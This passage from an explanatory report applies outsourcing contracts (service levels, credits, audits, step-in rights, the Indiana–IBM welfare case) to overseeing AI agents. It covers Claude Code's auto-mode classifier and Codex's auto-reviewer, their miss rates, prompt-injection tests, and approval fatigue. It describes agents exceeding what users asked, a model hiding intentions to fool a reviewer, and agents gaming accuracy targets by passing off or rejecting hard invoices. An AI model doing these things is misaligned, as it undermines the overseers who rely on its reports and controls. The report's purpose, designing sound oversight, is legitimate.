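| 98.0–98.9% | Minor | 1 |
| 97.0–97.9% | Serious | 2 |
| 96.0–96.9% | Severe | 3 |
| Below 96% | Below the minimum threshold | 4 |

The points double if the supplier misses the same target in consecutive periods. Suppose a contract measures availability monthly, and the supplier gets one point for 98.5% in January. If availability falls to 96.5% in February, the supplier gets six points instead of three, and another six if March is just as bad. A separate schedule converts the points into service credits.

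The measurement period matters because a service can meet its average target and still fail badly on one day. A 99% uptime target allows about seven hours of downtime in a 30-day month (720 hours), and those hours could all fall on payday.

Contracts also have exclusions, events that don't count against the supplier. The template lets the supplier book up to 48 hours of maintenance per period. If the period is a month, the system could be down for about 55 hours, or 7.6% of the time, and still meet its 99% target.

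The supplier measures its own performance and must report it within ten working days of the end of each period. The client can check the figures, for example by sending test transactions through the system, and can survey the users.

A cap limits the total credits, so the supplier knows the most it can lose through them. The cap can apply even to a critical failure. Under *Schedule 10 (Performance Levels)* (2025), from the Welsh public procurement site Sell2Wales, such a failure lets the buyer withhold the whole fee for the period, but only up to the cap. The buyer keeps its separate rights to terminate and to claim damages.

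The last element is the threshold at which repeated misses become grounds for ending the contract. The UK Government's *Call Off Schedule 3 (Service Levels, Service Credits and Performance Monitoring)* defines a critical failure as missing the same target in four consecutive periods, or six times in any twelve periods. The second test covers a supplier that misses a target every other month, a pattern that would never trigger the template's doubling rule. Under the Crown Commercial Service's *Framework schedule 22 service levels*, a critical failure gives the client the right to terminate.

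In the UK Government's *Schedule 4 (KPIs, Service Levels and Service Credits)*, the parties to an IT contract agreed that the size of service credits would reflect what a failure costs the business. This is sensible, but clients don't always do it, and some contracts suspend credits for a while. The Government Commercial Agency's *Call Off Schedule 14 Performance Levels* allows a "KPI holiday" (a KPI is a key performance indicator), during which the supplier reports its results but owes no credits. It's fair to give a new service time to settle, but the client often decides during this period whether to expand it.

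### Indiana's welfare contract with IBM

In December 2006, Indiana signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM to modernize what Governor Mitch Daniels had called "America's worst welfare system". Until then, each family had a caseworker in its county office. Under the new system, people would apply online or by phone, and any available worker would handle the next task. About 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to IBM's team.

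IBM's team first took over the old process in all 92 counties and then began switching them to the new system in waves:

| Date | Decision | Counties on the new system | Evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2007 | State approves the pilot | 12 | No live results yet |
| March 2008 | State approves a second wave | 39 | Unanswered calls and late applications in the pilot |
| May 2008 | State approves a third wave | 59 | Two months of results from the second wave |
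| September 2008 | State and IBM suspend the rollout for flood relief | 59 | First KPIs for the new system take effect |

The pilot went badly from the beginning. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) describes overwhelmed call centers that left tens of thousands of calls unanswered. The state still more than tripled the number of counties five months later, and two months after that it added another 20.

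The federal agency that oversees food stamps then recommended that Indiana delay any further rollout, according to Government Technology's *Feds Suggest Indiana FSSA Halt Welfare Automation Pilot*. In its letter, the agency warned that timeliness was declining in the pilot region. By the agency's figures, the share of applications that participating counties approved within 30 days fell from 85% before the change to less than 50% afterward.

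Mitch Roob, who ran the state's welfare agency, replied that the counties approved most applications within 60 days, which he said was the federal limit. But federal law requires a decision on most food stamp applications within 30 days, according to the business newspaper IBJ.

No further counties joined after the third wave, but accounts of the halt differ. Roob said flooding stopped the rollout in June 2008, and the formal suspension followed in September. Wu and Meyer date the halt to January 2009 and attribute it to poor performance. IBJ reported that Roob's successor, Anne Murphy, paused the rollout for the same reason soon after taking over in 2009. Probably the floods stopped the expansion and the poor results kept it from restarting.

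In March 2009, Murphy sent IBM a list of 36 problems, and in July the two sides agreed on a plan to correct them. By September, the technology was better and there were more staff, but applications were no more timely. The state then decided to bring back local offices and face-to-face meetings, but couldn't agree with IBM on a price for this. On October 15, 2009, less than three years into the contract, the state gave IBM notice of termination.

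### IBM met most of its targets

When the state ended the contract, IBM was consistently meeting 19 of its 24 KPIs, including those for system availability, document scanning and help center availability. It kept missing others, including the one for processing applications on time, which was the main thing applicants needed. The Navy's network had the same problem. Its help desk and uptime figures were good, but it supported people's work poorly.

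According to Chief Judge Vaidik (2014) in *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation*, the KPIs for the new system were supposed to apply only once all 92 counties had switched. The state and IBM later agreed to bring eleven of them forward, but only to September 1, 2008, almost four months after the state had approved the last wave. The service levels for accuracy never took effect.

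The penalties also gave IBM much more to lose from a late transition than from bad service. Missing a transition milestone cost IBM $150,000 to $350,000, while missing a KPI cost $500 to $5,000. The state paid IBM about $12 million a month on average, so the largest KPI penalty was about 0.04% of a month's fee. The same share of the invoice agent's monthly fee would be a credit of about $20.

IBM also argued that 21 of the 36 problems on Murphy's list didn't relate to any measure in the contract, and that six more related to standards not yet in force. If that's right, only nine of the complaints were about something the state was measuring at the time.

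Wu and Meyer compared the 59 counties with most of the counties that never switched, before and after the change. They estimate that after one year the switch had reduced enrollment by 15% in food stamps, 24% in cash assistance for families, and 4% in Medicaid (public health insurance for people with low incomes). Medicaid enrollment was still 2% lower six years after the rollout, long after the state had abandoned the system.

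Some of the damage may have come from efforts to meet the targets. Wu and Meyer cite research by Virginia Eubanks, who found that call center workers with a backlog sometimes recommended denying applications early to make their work look more timely. Applicants then had to appeal or reapply, which could take months. A wrongful denial on day 29 counts as a timely decision, so a client that measures only speed may reward the supplier for it.

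### Ten years of argument over blame

Indiana and IBM sued each other in May 2010. The case matters for staged expansion because both sides had good arguments, and the courts took a long time to decide between them.

IBM argued that the state had benefited greatly from what it paid for, with less fraud, lower costs, an electronic filing system and more welfare recipients working. State officials had praised the project. In October 2008, one gave IBM mostly nines and tens out of ten for customer satisfaction, and in December Daniels called the new system "far better than what preceded it". The state had also expanded IBM's work eleven times, at an added cost of $178 million.

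IBM could also point to bad luck. A severe recession began soon after the pilot, and Indiana's unemployment rate more than doubled. Floods in 2008 led the state to reassign about a third of the workforce to emergency applications. The state had also added a health insurance program that attracted far more applicants than the state had forecast. An IBM lawyer told the appeals court that the state had underpaid the company early in the contract, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *State, IBM contest $62 million award for canceled welfare contract*.

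IBM's last argument was that the design was at fault. The state had chosen to end face-to-face meetings, and Daniels called this "a flawed concept" when he canceled the contract.

The state replied that IBM had failed at the central task of giving poor people timely decisions that complied with federal law. IBM's executives admitted that the state had good reason to be dissatisfied in 2009. The contract had procedures for a recession or a flood, but IBM hadn't used them, and the state had already paid it extra for the health insurance program. IBM had also agreed to build the design.

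In 2012, the trial judge ruled for IBM. He accepted that as many as 80,000 of a million applications might have been late, but weighed this against the benefits. He also ruled that IBM had met its obligations on the missed KPIs by paying the penalties. The law firm Pillsbury concluded from the case that a client should set meaningful credits or none, because a supplier will take a trivial credit as a sign that the target is unimportant.

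The Court of Appeals reversed the decision in 2014. In 2016 the Indiana Supreme Court agreed that IBM was in material breach, a breach serious enough to justify termination, but for different reasons. Justice David (2016), in *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation*, found that no single breach was enough. He relied on the contract's own test, which allowed the state to terminate over a series of smaller breaches that were material together. Paying the penalties didn't excuse the failures, because the contract expressly preserved the state's right to terminate.

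David was also unimpressed by the praise and the extra work. He thought the praise mostly compared the new system with the old one, and he found it unsurprising that the state gave more welfare work to the company already doing it. His view seems right, but it took years of litigation to establish. A client that expands a supplier's scope despite poor results should record its reservations at the time, or the supplier may later use the expansion as evidence that the client was satisfied.

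The trial court then awarded the state $128 million in damages, and Justice David (2019), in *International Business Machines Corporation v. State of Indiana*, upheld the award. But the state owed IBM $9.5 million for equipment it had kept, and $40 million in fees it had agreed to in 2006 for taking over seven of IBM's subcontracts. It needed those subcontracts for about a month to keep the service running while it negotiated new ones. After these sums and some small fees for extra work were deducted, IBM owed $78.2 million.

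One judge, Justice Slaughter, dissented over most of the damages. He argued that IBM had never promised to build the more expensive replacement system, so the state's extra spending on it shouldn't count as direct damages. He thought counting it left the state better off than if IBM had kept its promises, and that future suppliers would charge more to cover the risk. The court was still settling the interest on IBM's share in October 2019, ten years after the termination notice, according to Indiana Courts.

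### A missed target should stop the expansion

Indiana had a pilot, a phased rollout, written targets and penalties, and it knew early on that the pilot was going badly. But it had no rule that made the next wave of the rollout depend on the results.

Suppose the contract had barred expansion to new counties until the pilot counties matched their rate before the change, deciding at least 85% of applications within 30 days, for three months in a row. On the federal figures, the pilot would have failed this test, and the other 47 counties would have kept their caseworkers while IBM tried to fix the problems. People in the 12 pilot counties would still have suffered, but Indiana could have returned 12 counties to the old process far more easily than 59.

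In September 2009, the state told the federal food stamp agency that it "strongly agrees" with requiring consistent performance over several consecutive months before any further rollout. By then the new system had been running in 59 counties for more than a year.

The client can also halt expansion before anyone settles who is to blame for delays. Whether IBM should pay for applications processed late depends on how much of the delay came from the recession, the floods and the state's own decisions, but applicants in the next county will wait just as long whoever is at fault. Wu and Meyer's comparison suggests that a halt would have helped here, since the recession and the floods also hit counties that never switched.

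The main objection to pausing the expansion is cost, because the client has to run two systems in the meantime and the supplier may have idle staff and equipment. A supplier that also faces a six-figure penalty for missing a transition milestone has a strong reason to make its results look better than they are. The contract should therefore specify who pays during a pause, and should suspend the milestone penalties when the cause is outside the supplier's control.

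### Targets for an agent

An agent can be available all month and pay the wrong people, so its targets should measure results instead of uptime, as Mayer Brown proposes. For the invoice agent, the company might start with three targets, each of which an agent could meet while doing a poor job:

| Metric | Monthly target | How a poor agent could still meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99% of the invoices it completes are correct | It passes every difficult invoice to a clerk |
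| Timeliness | 95% of invoices completed within five working days | It rejects invoices that it can't resolve in time |
| Complaints | No more than 20 justified complaints | It overpays suppliers, who are unlikely to complain |

These results can occur without the agent intending them. A developer that adjusts the agent's instructions until the figures look good may produce them without noticing.

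Suppose the agent passes 1,500 of the month's 10,000 invoices to clerks and makes 85 errors on the other 8,500. It has met its 99% target, but the clerks still handle 15% of the invoices, including most of the hard cases. The company can guard against this by also limiting how many invoices the agent may pass on or reject. It should check a random sample of the rejections too, because a wrongly rejected invoice is equivalent to one of Indiana's early denials.

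The developer might reasonably ask to exclude illegible scans from the service level calculation, or days when the company's purchasing system is down. But if the agent decides which scans are illegible, it can exclude its own failures. Someone else should make that decision, and the monthly report should show how many invoices were excluded.

Service credits are capped, so they may cover only part of the company's losses from errors. If the contract puts 10% of the $50,000 monthly fee at risk, the largest possible credit is $5,000. An error rate of 1% affects about 100 invoices, worth $40,000 in total. The company won't lose all of that, since some errors will be wrong account codes and it can recover some wrong payments. But if the error rate doubles, the affected invoices are worth $80,000 and the credit still can't exceed $5,000.

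A credit this small may not even persuade the developer to fix the problem. If better performance would cost $8,000 a month, the developer saves $3,000 by paying the credit instead. The company could put more of the fee at risk, but the developer would probably raise its price in return, and even a full refund would be only $50,000.

If the company runs the agent itself, there is no fee to reduce, so a missed target has to affect the agent's permissions. Under one simple rule, an agent that misses a target in any month would get no new permissions until it has met all its targets for three months in a row. Repeated misses would also trigger a demotion. The company should use the same rule when it pays a developer, since a service credit doesn't protect the next group of invoices.

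### Severe errors that an average hides

Indiana's overall figures hid its worst failures. If 80,000 of a million applications were late, 92% were on time. Federal law gave the state seven days to decide on food stamps for applicants with income below $150 a month and no more than $100 on hand. But in September 2009, the state met that deadline in fewer than half of these cases, according to IBJ.

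Averages can also hide who bears the harm. Wu and Meyer found that people who lost benefits at renewal tended to be needier, with lower incomes and more disabilities, while those who dropped out when first applying tended to be less needy. A single average across both groups would have hidden this difference.

The same thing can happen with invoices. Compare two invented months in which the agent handles 10,000 invoices:

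| | Errors | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 80 overpayments of $20 | 99.2% | $1,600 |
| April | 9 overpayments of $20, and one forged change of bank details that diverts $60,000 | 99.9% | $60,180 |

The agent meets its 99% target in both months, and its accuracy looks much better in April. Weighting errors by the money involved would help, but the company would still learn about the forgery only after the money was gone.

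For errors like this, the company needs hard limits that the agent may not break even once, however good its average is. Some can be set at zero. For example, a single change to a supplier's bank details without a phone call to the supplier would stop all expansion until someone had found the cause.

The payment system can enforce other limits in advance by refusing any instruction that breaks them. A limit of $5,000 per payment isn't enough alone, since an agent stuck in a loop could approve 1,000 payments of $4,900 and spend more than the company's normal total for the month. A daily limit of $250,000, compared with the usual $200,000 in payments, would stop it after 51 payments. The company would need a higher limit for the last two days of the month, when a third of the invoices arrive.

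Outsourcing contracts rarely have limits that make a failure impossible. Indiana could penalize IBM for a late decision but couldn't prevent one. An agent acts through software, so the company can block some harmful actions outright instead of dealing with the harm afterward.

Hard limits cover only the errors that somebody has thought of. An agent that may not pay more than $5,000 at a time could still split a false $9,000 invoice into two payments of $4,500, unless there is also a limit per supplier. If the company sets the limits too low, they will block so many genuine payments that staff get used to raising the limits. Eighty small overpayments a month would break none of these rules, so the company still has to measure the average.

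## Human approval, audits and automated checks

Eighty small overpayments count against an agent only if somebody finds them. Outsourcing clients also have to find their suppliers' mistakes, and they usually change how they check as a supplier's scope grows.

### From approving every item to auditing the supplier

At first, the client's staff approve individual items. A company that has just outsourced its payroll might check every payslip before anyone gets paid. This can stop errors before they do harm, but it's slow, and a client that keeps checking everything is still doing much of the work it pays the supplier to do.

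Once the supplier has a good record, the client can switch to **sampling**. The client then checks a random share of the work to estimate the error rate, plus every item where a mistake would be expensive. For the invoice agent, checking all 10,000 invoices a month at $2 each would cost $20,000, or 40% of the agent's fee, while checking a random 800 would cost $1,600. Most errors outside the sample will go through, so sampling suits mistakes that the company can find later and reverse.

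**Audits** examine how the supplier works as well as what it produces. Audit rights typically let the client, or an accounting firm acting for it, inspect records and systems and interview staff. The contract sets how much notice the client must give, how often it may audit and who pays. The rights should also cover subcontractors and allow an audit at short notice if the client suspects fraud.

A supplier with hundreds of clients can't easily host hundreds of audits, so it may pay an independent auditor for one report that every client can read. A "type 1" report covers whether the supplier's controls are well designed on a particular date, and a "type 2" report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. For the invoice agent, a type 1 audit would confirm that somebody set the payment limit at $500. A type 2 audit would also check the bank statements for payments above $500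 that went out without approval.

An agent is easier to audit than a supplier in one respect, because auditors can give it the same invoice again and see whether the answer changes. But they should take their evidence from the bank and the purchasing system, not from the agent's summary of its own work. The Navy's testers found serious flaws in performance data that EDS had collected about itself.

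The client also holds regular reviews with the supplier, perhaps monthly to discuss missed targets and unresolved problems, and quarterly to discuss changes in scope. Someone at a review might notice that clerks are correcting fewer invoices while suppliers complain more.

All these checks need a **retained team**, the people the client keeps to manage the supplier. It usually includes a service manager, someone who understands the contract and its charges, and a few experts who could still do the work themselves. A reviewer who has never processed a foreign credit note may not notice that the agent got one wrong. The invoice company could have its two remaining clerks process some invoices from scratch each week, without seeing the agent's answers. This would slow the loss of their skills and reveal errors they might have approved if they were only reviewing the agent's work.

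### How Claude Code's permissions widened

The AI company Anthropic has similarly moved away from item-by-item approval with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software on a developer's computer. Claude Code has several permission modes. In manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, it asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The least restrictive mode skips nearly all checks, and Anthropic recommends it only on isolated machines.

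In March 2026, Anthropic added an intermediate option called auto mode, in which a second AI model, called a classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced it as a limited preview for Team plan customers and still advised them to use it in isolated environments.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design. Claude Code can read files and edit those in the current project without involving the classifier, since a developer can review and undo the edits. Most other actions go through a quick filter that leans toward blocking. If the filter flags an action, the classifier reasons about it at more length before deciding. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, which might affect its decision.

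When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

Anthropic then widened its use in steps:

| Date in 2026 | Who got auto mode |
|---|---|
| March | Team customers, as a preview they could turn on |
| August 14 | New Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, by default |
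| Late October | New sessions in most Claude apps on the same plans, by default |

As in a phased rollout, large business customers initially had to opt in, which gave their administrators time to review the change. But Anthropic justified the change by arguing that it had found a better checker than the typical user, not that users rarely had to correct the agent. In ExxonMobil's scheme, too, better safeguards can justify more autonomy.

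### Testers who approved dangerous commands

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. To find out how well people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor.

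The testers did coding work in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers also showed approval fatigue, a decline in attention as prompts accumulate. They stopped about 17% of commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

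The classifier missed only six of the commands that the testers stopped. Using both checks would therefore have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, so a reviewer who clicks through prompts adds very little to the classifier.

These results have important limits. The testers weren't working in their own code and had nothing to lose if a command deleted it. The comparison is with typical reviewers, so it doesn't show how well a careful expert would do on a few important actions. The planted commands also don't show how often the classifier blocks harmless ones. In Anthropic's earlier test on 10,000 real actions by its own employees, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted.

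Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety system had flagged for review. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own modes, and some may have chosen manual approval because their work was riskier.

### Outside tests of the classifier

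Anthropic commissioned the testing firm Trajectory Labs to try prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models running in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the classifier helps, because fewer than 0.1% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it.

The software developer Simon Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he points out that 11% of the planted commands still got through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

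*Shall We Approve?* (2026), an independent test, used pairs of dangerous and safe tasks that differed only in code the approver normally wouldn't see. With Claude Code's classifier as the approver, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. With an approver that received a report of each command's effects instead, the figure fell to 6.9%.

People also struggle to judge an action when the approval prompt doesn't show its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents' handling of files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt gave too little information, for example because it named a script without showing what the script would do.

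The invoice company should bear this in mind when it designs its approval screen. A clerk who sees "Approve invoice 4471?" has almost nothing to judge, but might stop and call the supplier if the screen showed "Pay $4,900 to a bank account added yesterday".

### Where people should still review

Anthropic still recommends that users themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business and its customers depend on. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who normally uses auto mode but checks each action by hand when working on these systems. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, also checks by hand before Claude Code sends comments on other people's code.

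Human review is still worth recommending even though people missed 86% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, because reading five important requests is a different task from clicking through hundreds of routine ones. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans it presents. They may reject many plans out of preference rather than because of danger, but they do seem to read them.

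Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, shows how people's habits vary with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval about 20% of the time. Among those with around 750 sessions, this rises to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work the agent does before it stops.)

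Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary, much as an outsourcing client does when it replaces approval of each item with monitoring. The explanation is plausible, although people who go on to use the tool 750 times may have differed from other users from the start. Not all interruptions are about safety, since users most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical context or a correction. Users also can't interrupt an action that finishes before they can react, such as a payment that takes one second.

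Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or bad practices approved actions this way more often than others, so warning clerks about fraud may not be enough to make them check properly. Asked what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, developers called for firm limits, visible actions or a way to undo mistakes in over half of their answers.

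### OpenAI's automatic reviewer

OpenAI made a similar change to its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. Codex works inside a sandbox that restricts which files it can change and whether it can use the network, and it must ask before doing anything outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes how a separate agent now answers these requests for users who opt in.

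In an illustration using 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, the sandbox allowed 9,280 without review. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the denied actions and referred the other three to a person. Under manual approval, it would have interrupted people 720 times.

The reviewer denied 90.3% of artificial test cases in which the agent went too far. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer doesn't guarantee security, since their testers found ways to mislead it. A model hiding its intentions could also make a harmful request look innocent, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions.

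Most of the reduction in prompts came from the sandbox, which needs no judgment about individual actions. The invoice company could apply its checks in the same order. Its payment system would enforce the fixed limits, an automated check would review unusual payments within them, and clerks would handle only the few cases the check couldn't settle.

### When fewer approvals catch more errors

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending more of an agent's actions to a person for review can make the agent less safe, because each routine request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. The testers' results show how this could happen.

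Suppose a clerk reviews 500 invoices a day and, like the testers, catches 17% of the errors in the first 50 and 5% after that. If the errors are spread evenly across the invoices, the clerk catches 0.1 × 17% + 0.9 × 5% = 6.2% of them. Suppose instead that software picks out the 50 riskiest invoices, which contain 60% of the errors, and the clerk reviews only those. The clerk then catches 0.6 × 17% = 10.2% of the day's errors while reviewing a tenth as many invoices.

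Both results are very poor, and real clerks may do much better with invoices than the testers did with commands. The comparison also depends on how well the software chooses the 50 invoices. If they contained less than about 36% of the errors, the clerk would catch more by reviewing everything.

People can do better when there are fewer prompts and problems are common. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people without software backgrounds. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on each action individually stopped about 60% of those seven.

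Another group in the experiment set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved many of the unwanted actions when the agent asked, and stopped only about 40%. The invoice company should therefore choose "never" for changes to bank details instead of relying on someone to say no at the time.

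### What missed errors do to a promotion rule

Under the promotion rule described earlier, an agent can move up once people correct no more than 3% of its outputs. But the correction rate depends on the reviewers as well as the agent. If *e* is the agent's true error rate and *c* is the share of errors that reviewers catch, the recorded correction rate is:

ρ = *e* × *c*

If an agent is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers catch 13.6% of its errors, its correction rate is 1.36%, well under the 3% limit it has to meet. In a window of 200 invoices, it makes about 20 mistakes and the clerks correct two or three.

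The next table shows how poorly an agent could perform and still pass, using catch rates from different settings. One rate comes from a study cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). In that study, doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the errors researchers had planted.

| Reviewers | Share of errors caught | Highest true error rate with a 3% correction rate |
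|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts | about 5% | 60% |
| Anthropic's testers overall | 13.6% | 22% |
| Doctors checking draft messages | 25–33% | 9–12% |
| Yan's participants approving each action | about 60% | 5% |
| Claude Code's classifier on the testers' commands | 89% | 3.4% |

Approval fatigue can also make an agent appear to improve. If the agent's true error rate stays at 10% while the clerks go from catching 17% of its errors to catching 5%, the correction rate falls from 1.7% to 0.5%, which meets the rule's requirement of improvement.

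### Measuring the catch rate with seeded checks

A seeded check estimates *c* as the share of planted errors that the reviewers catch. Someone outside the reviewing team, such as an internal auditor, should plant them. Dividing the correction rate on the real items by *c* gives an estimate of the true error rate:

*e* ≈ ρ ÷ *c*

Suppose the auditor adds 50 invoices with wrong account codes to 2,000 real ones. The clerks catch 20 of the 50, so *c* is 40%. They also correct 30 of the real invoices, a correction rate of 1.5%. The agent's true error rate is about 1.5% ÷ 0.4 = 3.75%, which is above the 3% limit, so the agent should fail.

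Fifty planted errors give only a rough estimate, however. The clerks' catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 54%, which puts the agent's error rate between 2.8% and 5.4%. If the auditor planted 500 errors and the clerks caught 200, the range would narrow to about 3.4–4.2%, ignoring chance variation in the number of real corrections. At the same density, this would take 20,000 real invoices, or two months. The auditor could finish sooner by planting errors more densely, but clerks who keep finding mistakes will become more alert than usual.

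The calculation also assumes that every correction is right. If a second clerk finds that ten of the 30 corrections replaced a good code with a bad one, the real correction rate is 1%, the estimated error rate falls to 2.5%, and the agent passes. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI system for finding mistakes in research papers both by planting 90 mistakes to see how many it would find and by having people check whether the problems it reported in published papers were real.

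Choosing realistic errors is the hardest part. If the planted codes are absurd, such as stationery coded as aircraft fuel, the clerks might catch 80% of them but only 20% of the agent's subtler mistakes. A correction rate of 1.5% would then suggest an error rate of 1.9% when the true rate is 7.5%. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems, but acknowledges that nobody knows how closely those errors resemble the ones in real papers.

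The company can make its planted errors more realistic by reusing mistakes the agent has made before, such as those that suppliers reported. It should also plant omissions, such as a failure to deduct a credit note in an invoice test. The AI systems in Litvak's test together found 93 of the 100 errors, and all seven they missed were omissions. The company should calculate a separate catch rate for each important kind of error, since clerks may be better at spotting wrong totals than forged letters.

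A catch rate can also be estimated without planted errors, by having two people check the same invoices separately. The share of the first person's catches that the second also made is an estimate of the second person's catch rate. This estimate is usually too high, because both people tend to notice the obvious errors. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked 137 of the 143 commands that the testers stopped, which would suggest a catch rate of 96%, but its actual rate on all 1,053 commands was 89%.

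Seeded checks can test an automated checker in the same way, and the company should repeat them whenever the checker or the work changes. The clerks should know that some invoices contain planted errors, but not which ones. The payment system needs a full list of the planted invoices so it can block any that the clerks approve.

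## Step-in rights, withdrawal of permissions and exit

Checks like these may show that a supplier is failing, but the client can't always stop the service. If a payroll supplier collapses, the client's employees still expect their wages on Friday. The client may have to step in and run the service for a while, or move it elsewhere without interrupting it. A deployer that withdraws an AI agent's permissions also has to keep the work going.

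### How a step-in clause works

The Cabinet Office's *Core Terms* (2025), part of the British government's template contract for complex services, contains a detailed step-in clause. The client also has milder remedies, such as requiring a plan to fix the problem or making the supplier pay for a "remedial adviser" who works alongside its staff and recommends changes. According to the Cabinet Office's *Model Services Contract Guidance* (2025), the client can demand an adviser once performance is 75% of the way to a critical failure. After asking for one, the client cannot terminate over the same problem for 60 working days.

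If the client decides to step in, the process has six parts:

1. **Trigger.** The Cabinet Office's *Schedule 1 (Definitions)* (2025) lists six triggers. Two of them concern the supplier's failures: an event that would justify termination, and a default that seriously obstructs the service. The other four are an emergency, a regulator's advice to step in, a serious risk to health, safety, property or the environment, and the client's need to carry out a legal duty.
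2. **Notice.** The client tells the supplier in writing which services it will control, why, from what date and for how long. It must also state whether it thinks the supplier is at fault. The clause sets no minimum notice period.
3. **Who takes over.** The client can run the service itself or bring in a third party, which may have to sign a confidentiality agreement.
4. **Access.** The notice states whether the client needs to enter the supplier's premises. The most important subcontracts must allow step-in as well, or the client could take control of a service and find that a subcontractor won't cooperate.
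5. **Payment.** The client keeps paying the supplier's charges but deducts what the step-in costs it. If the monthly charge is £500,000 and the client spends £120,000 running a failing helpdesk, it pays £380,000. The supplier owes no service credits for work the client has taken over. It can recover its reasonable extra expenses if the client stepped in for a reason that wasn't the supplier's fault.
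6. **Return or termination.** The client gives notice of the date on which it plans to hand the service back. At least 20 working days before then, the supplier must submit a plan for resuming the work, and the client has to approve it. If the supplier never becomes ready, the client can end the contract, provided it has grounds to.

The triggers that don't depend on fault are valuable because fault takes a long time to establish. A client can't step in over a supplier's failure if the client's own actions caused it. Indiana and IBM argued over blame for ten years, but a client in a similar dispute could still step in immediately if people's safety was at risk.

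### Why clients rarely use it

Evidence on how often clients step in comes mostly from lawyers' experience. Clients rarely invoke the right and spend too much time negotiating it, according to Bristows' *A step-in to the unknown*, a law firm's commentary on a recent case. Lawyers at Morrison & Foerster complain in JD Supra's *Step-in to the real world* that clients often include the clause as boilerplate without considering whether they could use it. Blythe, Pilkington and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Outsourcing 2025*, report that New Zealand clients and suppliers agree on "soft" step-in rights far more often than on full takeover. A soft right lets the client make recommendations and work with the supplier on improvements, a role similar to the remedial adviser's.

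*Business Outsourcing Transactions* (Geis, 2010) examined 60 contracts that American companies had disclosed to investors. Only one let the client take direct control of part of the outsourced work, while 51 set service levels. Direct control isn't quite the same as a right to step in during an emergency, and Geis warns that the sample doesn't represent outsourcing in general.

A client may hesitate to step in partly because doing so can make it unclear who is responsible. *Termination and Step In Rights*, a presentation by the law firm DLA Piper, lists shared blame among the drawbacks, along with the possibility that the client won't fix the problem. If a client runs the helpdesk for a month and complaints rise, the supplier can blame the client.

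A supplier can also refuse to cooperate with a step-in. In October 2025, a publisher agreed to provide up to $8 million to finish the video game *Six Days in Fallujah*. The contract let the publisher take over development if the developer failed to correct unsatisfactory work. The publisher rejected one version, partly because computer-controlled characters stood motionless, and then tried to step in. The developer replied that it had already terminated the contract, and refused to hand over the source code.

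Both sides asked the High Court in London for control of the game until the trial. The judge refused both requests on August 17, 2026, according to Solicitors Journal's *High Court refuses to hand either side the 'keys to the kingdom'* (2026). He thought a replacement developer would need time to understand the code, and that a handover might be impossible to undo if the publisher turned out to be in the wrong. Bristows suggests placing source code with an independent third party in advance, an arrangement called escrow. Only eight of the contracts Geis studied included escrow terms.

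The threat of step-in can still be useful even if the client never carries it out. Suppliers strongly dislike handing over control, so a client that could plausibly take over has more influence in negotiations.

### The government takes over a prison

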